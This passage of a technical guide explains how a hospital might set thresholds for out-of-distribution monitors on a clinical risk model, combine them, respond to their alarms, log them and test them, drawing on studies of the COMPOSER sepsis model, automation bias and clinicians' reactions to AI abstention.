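The invented system produces 9,600 scores a day. If nearly all of them are for familiar cases, one monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 96 false alarms a day. With five independent monitors at 1% each, the chance that none of them flags a familiar case is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. At least one monitor therefore flags the other 4.9% of familiar cases, which is about 470 false alarms a day. Few wards could investigate that many, and staff who face constant false alarms may start to ignore them.

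To keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the hospital can set the threshold on each of the five monitors to give a rate of 0.2%. The total cannot exceed the sum of the five rates, whether or not the monitors are independent. It is lower if the monitors tend to flag the same patients. If all five always raise false alarms together, the ward gets about 19 false alarms a day, and the hospital could allow each monitor a higher rate without exceeding 1%.

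The equal split requires a larger reference set. With n reference cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than every reference score. For this to reach 0.2%, n must be at least 499. With 400 reference cases, the smallest p-value is about 0.25%, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. If the monitor scores patients with and without an X-ray differently, each group needs its own reference set of at least 499 cases.

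The split can be unequal. For example, the hospital could allow 0.6% for a check that catches wrong X-rays and 0.1% for each of the other four monitors. Each of those four would then need at least 999 reference cases.

The number of false alarms depends on how often a monitor runs as well as on its threshold. A patient's X-ray may stay in use for 48 hours, and its OOD score stays the same throughout. If the monitor rescores it every hour, one unusual X-ray can cause 48 alarms. At a hospital that takes 100 of these X-rays a day, scoring each one only once, on arrival, would produce about one false alarm a day at a 1% false alarm rate.

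### Rules for combining monitors

Under the 0.2% split, any monitor that crosses its threshold raises an alarm. The opposite rule raises an alarm only when monitors agree. Suppose two independent monitors check for the same fault, each with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 9,600 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 5% | 480 |
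| Alarm if either flags the case | 96% | 9.75% | 936 |
| Alarm only if both do | 64% | 0.25% | 24 |

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm is useful only when both respond to the same fault. A unit error in the blood results, for example, affects the table score but not the X-ray score, so a rule that required both monitors to agree would miss it.

Adding the scores is also risky. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two scores, in which an unfamiliar case tends to raise one by a standard deviation and lower the other by the same amount. The sum has the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar cases, so a threshold on it can't distinguish them.

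Their own rule sorts the p-values of one case from lowest to highest and sets a limit for each position. For five monitors and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises an alarm if the lowest p-value is at most 0.09%, the third lowest at most 0.26%, or the highest at most 0.44%, with corresponding limits for the second and fourth. These limits hold however the monitors depend on one another. An extra factor makes them stricter to allow for a reference set that is unrepresentative by chance.

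In tests on small everyday photographs, the rule combined up to 11 scores from one classifier. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, it detected 97% to 98% of the images from each of four foreign datasets, while the energy score alone detected 73% to 81% and Mahalanobis distance 83% to 91%. These results are for one network and one familiar dataset, but the others showed a similar pattern. A 10% rate would mean 960 false alarms a day on the ward. The foreign images also came from entirely different collections, whereas a hospital most needs to detect subtle changes.

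The equal split is probably the better starting point for the invented system because most of the faults it has to catch affect one modality. If a wrong laboratory value gives the table monitor a p-value of 0.15% and doesn't affect the other monitors, only the equal split raises an alarm. The sorted rule does better only when at least three monitors have moderately low p-values at once.

### Many scores from one patient

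The woman with pneumonia receives 24 scores a day, and her 15:00 score is close to her 14:00 score. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives several observations on each patient as an example of data that are not exchangeable. A reference set of 999 hourly scores might cover only 42 patients. If one of them has an unusual heart rhythm, that patient could supply the ten highest scores and so determine the 1% threshold for the entire ward.

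One remedy is to draw a single score at random from each reference patient. This restores exchangeability with a score from a new patient, but it discards most of the data, and the threshold changes with the draw. Dunn and colleagues also average the p-values from many such draws. The false-alarm rate is then proven only to be at most twice the chosen rate, though in practice it stays close to the chosen rate.

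Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) use all the scores but give each patient the same total weight. The method, from *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, amounts to this p-value for K reference patients:

p = (1 + sum over the reference patients of the share of their scores at least as high as the new score) / (K + 1)

If 16 of 999 reference patients each have a quarter of their scores at or above the new score, the sum is 4 and p is again 0.005. At a threshold of 1%, the average false-alarm rate is between 0.8% and 1%, provided no two patients have identical scores. The number of patients now limits how low the threshold can be set, so a rate of 0.2% needs at least 499 reference patients, however many hours each stayed.

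Neither remedy makes the alarms independent. The guarantee applies to an hour picked at random from a new patient's stay, so at a 1% false alarm rate the ward can still expect 96 false alarms a day. Those could be one alarm each for 96 patients or hourly alarms for four. If alarms were independent from hour to hour, a familiar patient would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a day and a 70% chance in five days.

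A persistence rule reduces scattered alarms by requiring a score to cross the threshold in two consecutive hours. If the hours were independent, this would cut 96 false alarms a day to about one. But if a familiar patient who crosses the threshold has a 60% chance of crossing it again an hour later, about 58 would remain. The hospital should measure this probability on its own data before relying on the rule. The rule also delays every true alarm by an hour, which is acceptable for a slow change in the signals but not for a film from the wrong patient.

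Per-patient limits address the opposite pattern, in which a few patients cause many alarms. After an alarm, the monitor stays silent about that patient for a fixed time. With a six-hour silence, the four patients with hourly alarms would cause 16 alarms a day instead of 96. The evaluation of COMPOSER, the sepsis model, used a six-hour silence after each sepsis alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that in two emergency departments, the silence lasted 8 hours if the nurse suspected no infection and 12 hours if treatment was under way or the nurse was going to notify a doctor.

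Silencing further alarms after the first can hide a new problem. If a harmless oddity in a patient's ECG sets off an alarm at 14:00, a mislabelled blood sample at 15:00 should still set off another. The silencing should therefore apply only to the monitor that raised the alarm and only for that patient, and it should end early if the p-value falls much further.

The monitor could instead compare each patient's current score with that patient's earlier scores, which would stop it from flagging a lifelong abnormality every day. With hourly scores, however, the smallest possible p-value after 24 hours is 1/25, or 4%, and a 1% threshold needs 99 earlier scores, or more than four days of data. The scores would also have to be exchangeable, which they are not when a patient is getting steadily worse.

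### How many alarms are correct

Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. If 2% of daily cases are unfamiliar and the monitor has 80% sensitivity, only 154 of its 624 alarms, or 25%, are correct. The table compares this with a stricter threshold, at which sensitivity falls to 50%, and with a ward where unfamiliar cases are ten times rarer.

| Unfamiliar cases | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Correct alarms |
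|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 624 | 25% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 190 | 51% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 5% | 494 | 3% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1% | 105 | 9% |

When unfamiliar cases are rare, nine out of ten alarms are false even with the strict monitor. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm. Fewer than one in ten alarms prevent a wrong prediction, because the primary model handles many unfamiliar inputs correctly.

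A team can also limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of cases, such as the 400 patients scored at 14:00. The monitor sorts their p-values from lowest to highest and gives the first an allowance of 1/400 of the chosen limit, the second 2/400, and so on. It flags every patient up to the last one whose p-value is within its allowance. With a limit of 50%, the tenth patient's allowance is 0.0125. If that patient's p-value is 0.012 and no later patient qualifies, the monitor flags the first ten patients.

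Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the average share of false alarms within the limit even though all the patients share one reference set. Stricter limits require more reference data. With a limit of 10%, flagging a single unfamiliar patient among the 400 requires a p-value of 0.00025 or lower, which is possible only with at least 3,999 reference cases.

Fisher's method merges many p-values into one test of whether a whole batch is familiar, but it can raise too many false alarms when all the p-values come from the same reference set. An unlucky reference set distorts them all in the same direction. With three times as many new cases as reference cases, a version meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. Tests for drift across many patients have to allow for this shared error.

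### COMPOSER and its indeterminate cases

COMPOSER is the best-documented clinical use of these ideas. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* describes its three modules. The first reduces the weight of old measurements and passes the result to an encoder. The second checks whether the resulting embedding is familiar enough for a prediction. If it is, the third calculates the risk of sepsis; otherwise, the system labels the case indeterminate.

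A new measurement has a weight of 1, which falls with age at a rate the model learns for each variable. At the rate set at the start of training, a day-old value has a weight of 0.54. Because the values are standardised, this weighting moves old results towards the training average.

The second module compares the embedding with two conformal sets of equal size, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. It measures the embedding's cosine similarity to those in each set, then calculates the share of the set that is at least as unusual as the new case. COMPOSER gives a prediction if this share is above 5% for either set. Using two sets is a sensible precaution because the sickest patients could look unfamiliar when compared with a single set made up mainly of patients without sepsis.

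The guarantee derived above does not apply to the 5% threshold. The developers selected the conformal sets from the training data by searching for the limits on missing values and prediction error that gave the best results, with more weight on finding sepsis than on avoiding false alerts. New patients are not exchangeable with examples selected this way. The formula also omits the +1 in the numerator and denominator.

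The results confirm that the threshold is not a false-alarm rate. The study covered 515,720 patients from two US health systems (the methods section calls them encounters, so some people may be counted more than once). Of more than 6 million hourly windows, COMPOSER withheld a prediction for about 20% of those without sepsis and 8% of those with it. If each conformal set had been a random sample of its group, at most about 5% of either group would have failed both comparisons. In the invented hospital, a 20% rate would withhold 1,920 scores a day.

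| Setting | Withheld without sepsis | Withheld with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER withheld its predictions for every sepsis window in a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis, so nearly all patients with sepsis received at least one prediction in time. That is reassuring for a system that scores patients every hour, because a case withheld at 14:00 may be acceptable at 15:00, but it would be less reassuring for a system that reads only one scan.

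The study reports that COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alerts than a simpler neural network. In intensive care at the second health system, false alerts fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient-hour. But the simpler network lacked the first module as well as the second, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from withholding cases. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The study reports that 23.0% of the simpler network's alerts were correct, compared with 24.3% for COMPOSER. But the simpler network had a 33% false positive rate and sepsis was present in 3% of windows, so at most about 9% of its alerts could have been correct if the study counted windows the same way throughout.

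### The deployment in two emergency departments

In December 2022, COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, began sending alerts to nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares the next five months with the preceding 23. Of the 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 arrived after the change. Their hospital mortality was 9.5%, which was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived.

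The expected figure, 11.4%, came from a statistical model that adjusted for season, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points, and the rest of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two departments.

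The alerts could plausibly have helped patients by speeding up treatment. Nurses answered more than half of them by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and patients whose nurses did so received antibiotics sooner. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 53.4%, against an expected 48.4%. But the hospital had also spent about six months preparing, with training sessions and staff surveys, and this alone could have made staff more alert to sepsis. Both departments adopted the system at the same time, so there was no concurrent comparison group.

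Even a perfect estimate of the system's benefit would not show that the monitor saved lives, because the study compares a period with the predictions, alerts, training and monitor to a period with none of them. To measure the monitor's effect, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to COMPOSER with or without the second module.

Such a trial would need about 4,100 patients with sepsis in each group, or nearly three years of admissions at these two departments, to detect a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5% with 80% power. The monitor's effect is presumably smaller than the whole system's, so the trial would have to be larger still. False alerts and missed cases are more realistic outcomes to compare. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on the study, reports that few clinical models tested in randomised trials have shown a meaningful benefit,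 which is another reason for caution.

### COMPOSER-LLM reads the notes of borderline patients

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that gives uncertain predictions a second check. The system sends an alert when COMPOSER's risk score is above 0.75 and none when it is below 0.5. Between these limits, a large language model searches the patient's clinical notes for signs such as fever or a positive blood culture. A separate formula then ranks 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. For these intermediate scores, the system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspected bacterial infection.

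This applies the rule that two monitors must agree, but only to borderline cases. It also saves computing, since the language model runs only about ten times a day.

| Patients | Version | Sensitivity | Correct alerts | False alerts per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | COMPOSER | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Past records | COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Live data, alerts hidden from staff | COMPOSER | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
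| Live data, alerts hidden from staff | COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

The counting rules favour the new version. An alert for a patient with sepsis counts as correct if severe sepsis is in the top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counts as false only if severe sepsis is ranked first. A patient without sepsis could therefore set off an alert that counts as neither, for example if severe sepsis is ranked third, so the true share of correct alerts is probably below 53%.

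Some of the false alerts may have been useful. Two doctors who co-wrote the study reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Staff never saw the alerts in the live test, so we cannot tell from the study whether the alerts would have helped patients. A team that copies the design should count every alert a nurse would receive, including those for patients in whom severe sepsis ranks second to fifth.

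## Deciding what happens after an alarm

An alarm about a prediction helps the patient only if the system or a staff member responds in time. Before the system goes live, the team should therefore choose a response for each monitor and a fallback to use until someone fixes the problem.

### Six possible responses

| Response | When it is safe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Repeating it is quick and the patient can wait | The same fault spoils the second measurement |
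| Show the prediction with a warning | The prediction is probably still useful | Staff read the number and ignore the warning |
| Withhold the prediction | It is likely to mislead, and someone will assess the patient without it | Staff take the blank for a low risk |
| Switch to a model that does not use the faulty modality | Developers have validated that model on similar patients | A change of model looks like a change in the patient |
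| Request expert review | An expert is available in time and can see something the system cannot | The case waits in a queue |
| Shut the system down | A fault affects many patients, or nobody knows how many | Staff are out of practice without the system |

Developers should validate the reduced model separately. Most patients without an X-ray never needed one, so a model that works well for them may do badly for a breathless patient whose X-ray the gate rejected. Developers should therefore also test it on patients who had an X-ray, with the image hidden. The ward may also have to change its limit. If the full model finds 80% of deteriorating patients at a limit of 15%, but the reduced model finds that many only at 12%, the ward should use 12% whenever the reduced model is running.

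Switching models can mislead staff who track a patient's score over time. If the score falls from 17% to 14% because the system stopped using the X-ray, a nurse may think the patient is improving. The screen should therefore mark the hour when the model changed.

NEWS2 is the last fallback because staff can calculate it by hand, but it is weaker. It also needs the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. If software calculates it from the same faulty monitor feed, the score will be wrong too, so a nurse has to take the observations in person.

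### When silence reassures

BEACON is a model that warns intensive-care staff in Bern, Switzerland, of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded its predictions for 212 patients over 114 days. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to use a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Earlier offline tests had shown only a minor effect because they left out the times at which measurements were missing. The invented system's age check accepts blood results up to 24 hours old, so it could pass results as old as these.

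Staff do take comfort from normal or low-risk results. One doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* had heard that the tool was highly sensitive, and described "mental reassurance" when it reported an X-ray as normal. In a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% trusted AI for stable ward patients and 47% for deteriorating ones. Staff probably check stable patients least often, so a falsely low score could go unchallenged longest for these patients. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term omission error for a failure to act because the software gave no prompt, and commission error for following wrong advice.

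An empty space on the ward screen could mean a low risk, a withheld score or a failed data feed. The screen should show each patient's score and when it was calculated, or the reason there is no score. If the list puts the highest scores first, patients without a score may appear at the bottom, below patients with a risk of 1%. The hypothetical system keeps them at the top until someone has assessed them.

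### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Undue reliance on machine advice is called automation bias. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten past intensive-care patients. Each case came with a predicted risk of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant data, both, or neither. When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without them. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse, and the notes barely helped. Most of the students were undergraduates (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025), so experienced ward nurses may respond differently.

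Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study in which wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

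Some clinicians have the opposite problem and rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially right kept their decision despite wrong advice in 86% of cases, but those who were initially wrong switched to the correct advice in only 10%. Because results differ this much, a hospital should measure how its own staff respond.

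Doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward caught most gross errors in treatment advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to choose drug and fluid doses for six mannequin patients with sepsis, before and after seeing advice written by the researchers. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion, but also 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot than a subtler error, such as a score of 9% that should be 22%.

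Eye-tracking recordings from 19 of the doctors showed that they did not look at the patient's chart and monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. A warning that reads only "check this prediction" may therefore not lead any doctors to recheck the data, so it should name the item to check.

### How clinicians respond to abstention and uncertainty

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested abstention with a model that uses much the same data as the invented system. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. For the other group, the message "the model defers to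 you" replaced all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers the treatment decisions for which the model's prediction was to be withheld.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The visible predictions for other conditions may also have drawn their attention. That could not happen in the invented system, which has only one score to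 withhold.

The order of the cases may have affected the rise in missed treatments from 31%, because clinicians always saw the cases without AI first. The rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference. The software also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of those withheld were wrong, a proportion no real monitor could match.

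There is less evidence on displaying uncertainty, and the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified only two studies of it. In one, showing the system's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the displayed certainty was high. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors made 270 assessments of outlines that a model had drawn on spinal scans. When uncertainty was displayed, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither change shows that the doctors caught more errors, and doctors who review faster and trust the model more could miss more errors.

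### Three alarms on the ward

An alarm message should state the problem, what the score is now based on and what the reader should do. The woman with pneumonia could set off each of these alarms at a different time. The deadlines are invented.

| | Detached lead | Unfamiliar X-ray | Conflict between modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | "ECG lead off since 13:52. Score uses pulse from finger probe. Reattach lead." | "X-ray unlike those used to test the model. Score without X-ray: 19%. Radiologist to read image." | "X-ray looks clear, but breathing is fast and oxygen low. Score withheld. Check whose X-ray this is." |
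| Recipient | Bedside nurse | Radiologist and informatics team, with a copy beside the score | Bedside nurse, then ward doctor |
| Deadline | 10 minutes | 1 hour for the radiologist, next working day for informatics | 10 minutes for the identity check, 30 for the doctor |
| Fallback | Pulse rate in place of heart rate | Reduced model with its own limit | NEWS2 by hand, and a doctor's review whatever the result |

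The bedside monitor already sounds an alarm for a detached lead, so the runtime monitor only adds a message beside the score. If the nurse has not reattached the lead after ten minutes, the message goes to the nurse in charge. If the pulse at the finger is missing too, someone must go to the patient at once.

Repeating the unfamiliar X-ray would expose the woman to more radiation, and a second image from the same new machine would probably be as unfamiliar to the model. The radiologist checks for a disease missing from the model's training data, while the informatics team checks whether other images from that machine have triggered alarms. With a score of 19%, she still needs a doctor's review. If the full model had scored her above its limit and the reduced model had scored her below, the review should still go ahead, because an alarm about the data is not evidence that she is well.

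In the third case, the X-ray of the man in the next bed has lowered the patient's score to 9%. The system cannot identify which input is wrong, so it withholds the score rather than treating the X-ray as the faulty input. The nurse compares the image with the patient's earlier X-rays. If they do not match, the nurse calls the radiographer; otherwise, the doctor looks for a medical cause.

### Who owns the alarm and who can switch the model off

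The nurse caring for the patient is responsible for responding to alarms about that patient's inputs. The informatics team handles problems with the data feeds and needs someone on call at night. The manufacturer handles faults in the model and the monitor, and must also report some of them to regulators. Its contract with the hospital should set a response time.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, who urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to act. The article distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending the system across a unit, and returning it to use. Schabacker also questioned how much protection nominal human review gives, since a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

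In the hypothetical hospital, any clinician may disregard a score. The nurse in charge or the on-call informatics engineer may suspend the system without asking anyone. A senior doctor and the head of informatics must act together to restart it, and can only do so after the test cases have given the expected scores. Restarting has the stricter rule because a needless suspension means working with NEWS2 for a few hours, while a premature restart could put wrong scores beside 400 patients' names.

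With a total false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitors should flag about four patients an hour. If they flag 40, the alarms probably have a shared cause, so the system sends one alarm to informatics instead of 40 to nurses. The engineer suspends the system if nobody can explain the alarms within an hour. The screen then clears the old scores and shows "Scores off since 03:20. Use NEWS2." The hospital should practise this with night staff as well as day staff.

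### What to log

Noori and colleagues propose a standard record, MedLog, with nine fields. For the unfamiliar X-ray, it might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event number, and the times of the request and the data retrieval |
| Model | Versions of the primary model, the monitor and its thresholds |
| User | The hourly scoring job, and the nurse who opened the result |
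| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | The signals and table, with a link to the X-ray |
| Internal artifacts | The X-ray's OOD score and p-value, and the unused score of 22% |
| Outputs | The score of 19% and the exact message |
| Outcomes | When the doctor came, the treatment, and whether the patient deteriorated |
| Feedback | The radiologist's comment that the image is sound |

Keeping the unused score lets the team find out later whether the monitor was right to reject it. MedLog opens the record when the request arrives, so a record exists even if the model crashes. At 9,600 scores a day, the invented hospital would create about 3.5 million records a year. A scheduling model in New York generated 2.9 million records in eight months.

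In Bern, staff complained of frequent BEACON alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, at similar rates whether or not patients later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending these alarms to doctors, who were already paying close attention to new patients. In Vietnam, the log of a tetanus model included five alerts that clinicians had dismissed or doubted in the six hours before one patient reached the most severe grade.

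### Does abstention shift the risk to overloaded staff?

Nurses could reasonably object that a system that returns uncertain cases to staff leaves the risk with whoever is on shift. Members of the New York State Nurses Association told a City Council committee that hospitals were spending money on AI projects while their units remained understaffed, according to Scientific American.

Each new alarm adds to the load on clinical staff. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 device alarms per intensive-care patient per day, more than 80% of which need no action. Staff exposed to so many alarms can develop alarm fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes an international standard that describes the result as a delayed, inadequate, inappropriate or absent response. *Correlates of burnout among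 Chinese ICU nurses* reports a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout, though this does not show that one causes the other.

The invented system raises 96 false alarms a day, about one for every four patients, which is few compared with 820 alarms per patient. If each one leads to a five-minute assessment, they still take eight hours of staff time a day. If the system withheld 20% of scores, as COMPOSER did for patients without sepsis, the assessments would take 160 hours a day, or more than thirteen 12-hour shifts. The objection would then be correct unless the hospital hired more staff.

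Abstention may also affect how staff use the remaining advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on personal finance in which an AI adviser withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, apparently because they had less of it to evaluate, while the others tended to accept less. This is weak evidence about nurses, but new staff may find a missing recommendation harder to deal with than experienced staff do.

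Showing every prediction would not remove the risk. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians who saw the mostly wrong predictions missed as many treatments as those who got the deferral message, and gave more unnecessary treatments. On a ward, however, most flagged predictions will be right, and withholding the correct ones wastes staff time and deprives staff of useful advice.

The hospital should decide how much staff time it can spare for assessing patients after alarms before it sets the thresholds. Two hours a day at five minutes each allows 24 assessments, or 0.25% of scores. Software can handle some other alarms by switching models or notifying informatics. The hospital can also reduce its existing alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a US study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% cut alarms that needed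 no action by 43% without compromising safety. If nobody can assess a patient by the deadline, withholding the score is no longer safe, and the system should show the reduced model's score with a warning.

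## Testing the monitor before clinical use

Before the system goes live, the team needs to know how many wrong predictions the monitors catch and how many correct ones they withhold. The team has to create most of its test cases because real faults are too rare to collect in time. If one X-ray in 1,000 shows the wrong patient and the hospital takes 100 a day, a mix-up happens about every ten days, and collecting 300 of them would take about eight years.

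### Building a test for each failure

The hospital starts with patients whose data was not used to train the model, fit the monitors or set the thresholds. It keeps all of a patient's scores on the same side of this split.

| Test | How to build it | What it may fail to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Injected fault | Convert a blood result with the wrong unit, freeze a signal or blur an X-ray | Faults that nobody thought of |
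| Masked modality | Hide the X-ray, the signals or the table in a complete record | Several feeds failing together |
| Swapped image | Insert an X-ray taken on the same ward on the same day | Other errors that follow from the same mistake |
| Held-out disease | Train without any tuberculosis patients, then test on them | A disease unlike any in the archive |
| Held-out scanner | Train without the X-rays from one machine | A machine that develops a fault |
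| Held-out hospital | Test on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data | The habits of a third hospital |
| Later period | Train on records up to 2023 and test on 2025 | Changes after 2025 |

The team also has to define a wrong prediction. Dario and colleagues ask only that a model be acceptably accurate, which suits a risk score better than a strict division into right and wrong. For an altered record, the team could count the score as wrong if the fault moves it across the ward's 15% limit. Records from a held-out hospital have no unaltered version to compare with, so the team has to use outcomes. It can count a score of 15% or less as wrong if the patient then deteriorated, although some of those scores will have been reasonable.

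*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing unfamiliar test patients from three groups: those outside fixed limits such as age, those outside limits that can change such as treatment, and those with a new or rare disease. If the developers excluded such patients from training, the existing detector can score them immediately. Otherwise, the developers have to withhold a group from training and train a new detector, which a hospital with a finished product may be unable to do.

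Zadorozhny and colleagues tested six detectors on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The clinical task was to predict readmission or death after discharge, so the familiar data came from each patient's last day in intensive care. The best detector, a density model, flagged patients four to five days from discharge as unfamiliar almost perfectly. It also detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90.

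The same test could mislead the invented hospital. Patients far from discharge are generally sicker, and if the ward monitor flagged them for being sicker, it would withhold scores from the people the system is meant to help. The guidelines also call for doctors to review the patients with the highest OOD scores and the values that raised those scores, which offers some protection.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

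An OOD AUROC for the held-out scanner measures how well a monitor separates the new machine's X-rays from the old ones, but not whether the model misread them. Guérin and colleagues found that even a simulated perfect OOD detector let many errors through. They also found that OOD results are a poor way to choose between monitors. They compared six monitors on 54 combinations of dataset and network, and the ranking changed when they counted errors caught instead of OOD images detected.

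In medical imaging, too, the unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), models that outline structures in scans did well on some cases that differed from their training data and failed on some familiar ones, especially scans of COVID-19 and kidney tumours. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts Guérin and colleagues' criterion.

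Suppose 80 of 1,000 test predictions are wrong, and the monitor flags 100 predictions, of which 30 are wrong. The table compares this result with flagging 100 predictions at random and with a perfect ranking.

| | Monitor | Random, on average | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged | 30 | 8 | 80 |
| Correct predictions withheld | 70 | 92 | 20 |
| Errors among the other 900 | 50 (5.6%) | 72 (8%) | 0 |

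The monitor lowers the error rate among the remaining predictions from 8% to 5.6%, but it also withholds 70 correct predictions and misses 50 of the 80 errors. Random flagging leaves the error rate at 8% and withholds 11.5 correct predictions for every error it catches, compared with 2.3 for the monitor.

The 5.6% error rate excludes the 100 patients whose predictions the monitor withheld. Staff have to decide about them unaided, and total errors fall only if they make fewer than 30 mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians who saw a deferral message made the right treatment decision 55% of the time. At that rate, staff would make 45 mistakes and the total would rise from 80 to 95. The study used difficult treatment decisions, so the rate on the ward may differ, but the calculation shows that withholding predictions could increase total errors.

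*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), a measure that covers every possible threshold. To calculate it, evaluators rank predictions by confidence, withhold the least confident ones step by step, record the error rate among the rest at each step and average these rates. A lower AURC is better.

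AURC measures the model and the monitor together, which matters when a monitoring method changes the model. On two everyday photo datasets, ConfidNet separated right answers from wrong ones better than Monte Carlo dropout did. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout-trained classifier with Monte Carlo dropout had the lower AURC.

No published method in the study beat softmax confidence across the full range of realistic changes. OOD methods did best mainly on images from entirely different datasets. On microscope images of lymph nodes that differed from the training images, Mahalanobis distance did worse than maximum softmax probability from the same type of network, with an AURC of 9.5% compared with 6.3%.

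Mahalanobis distance, the suggested starting point for the hypothetical system's signals and X-rays, may detect data from a new machine but still be poor at ranking predictions by their chance of error. The team should test how well it does this before using it to withhold scores.

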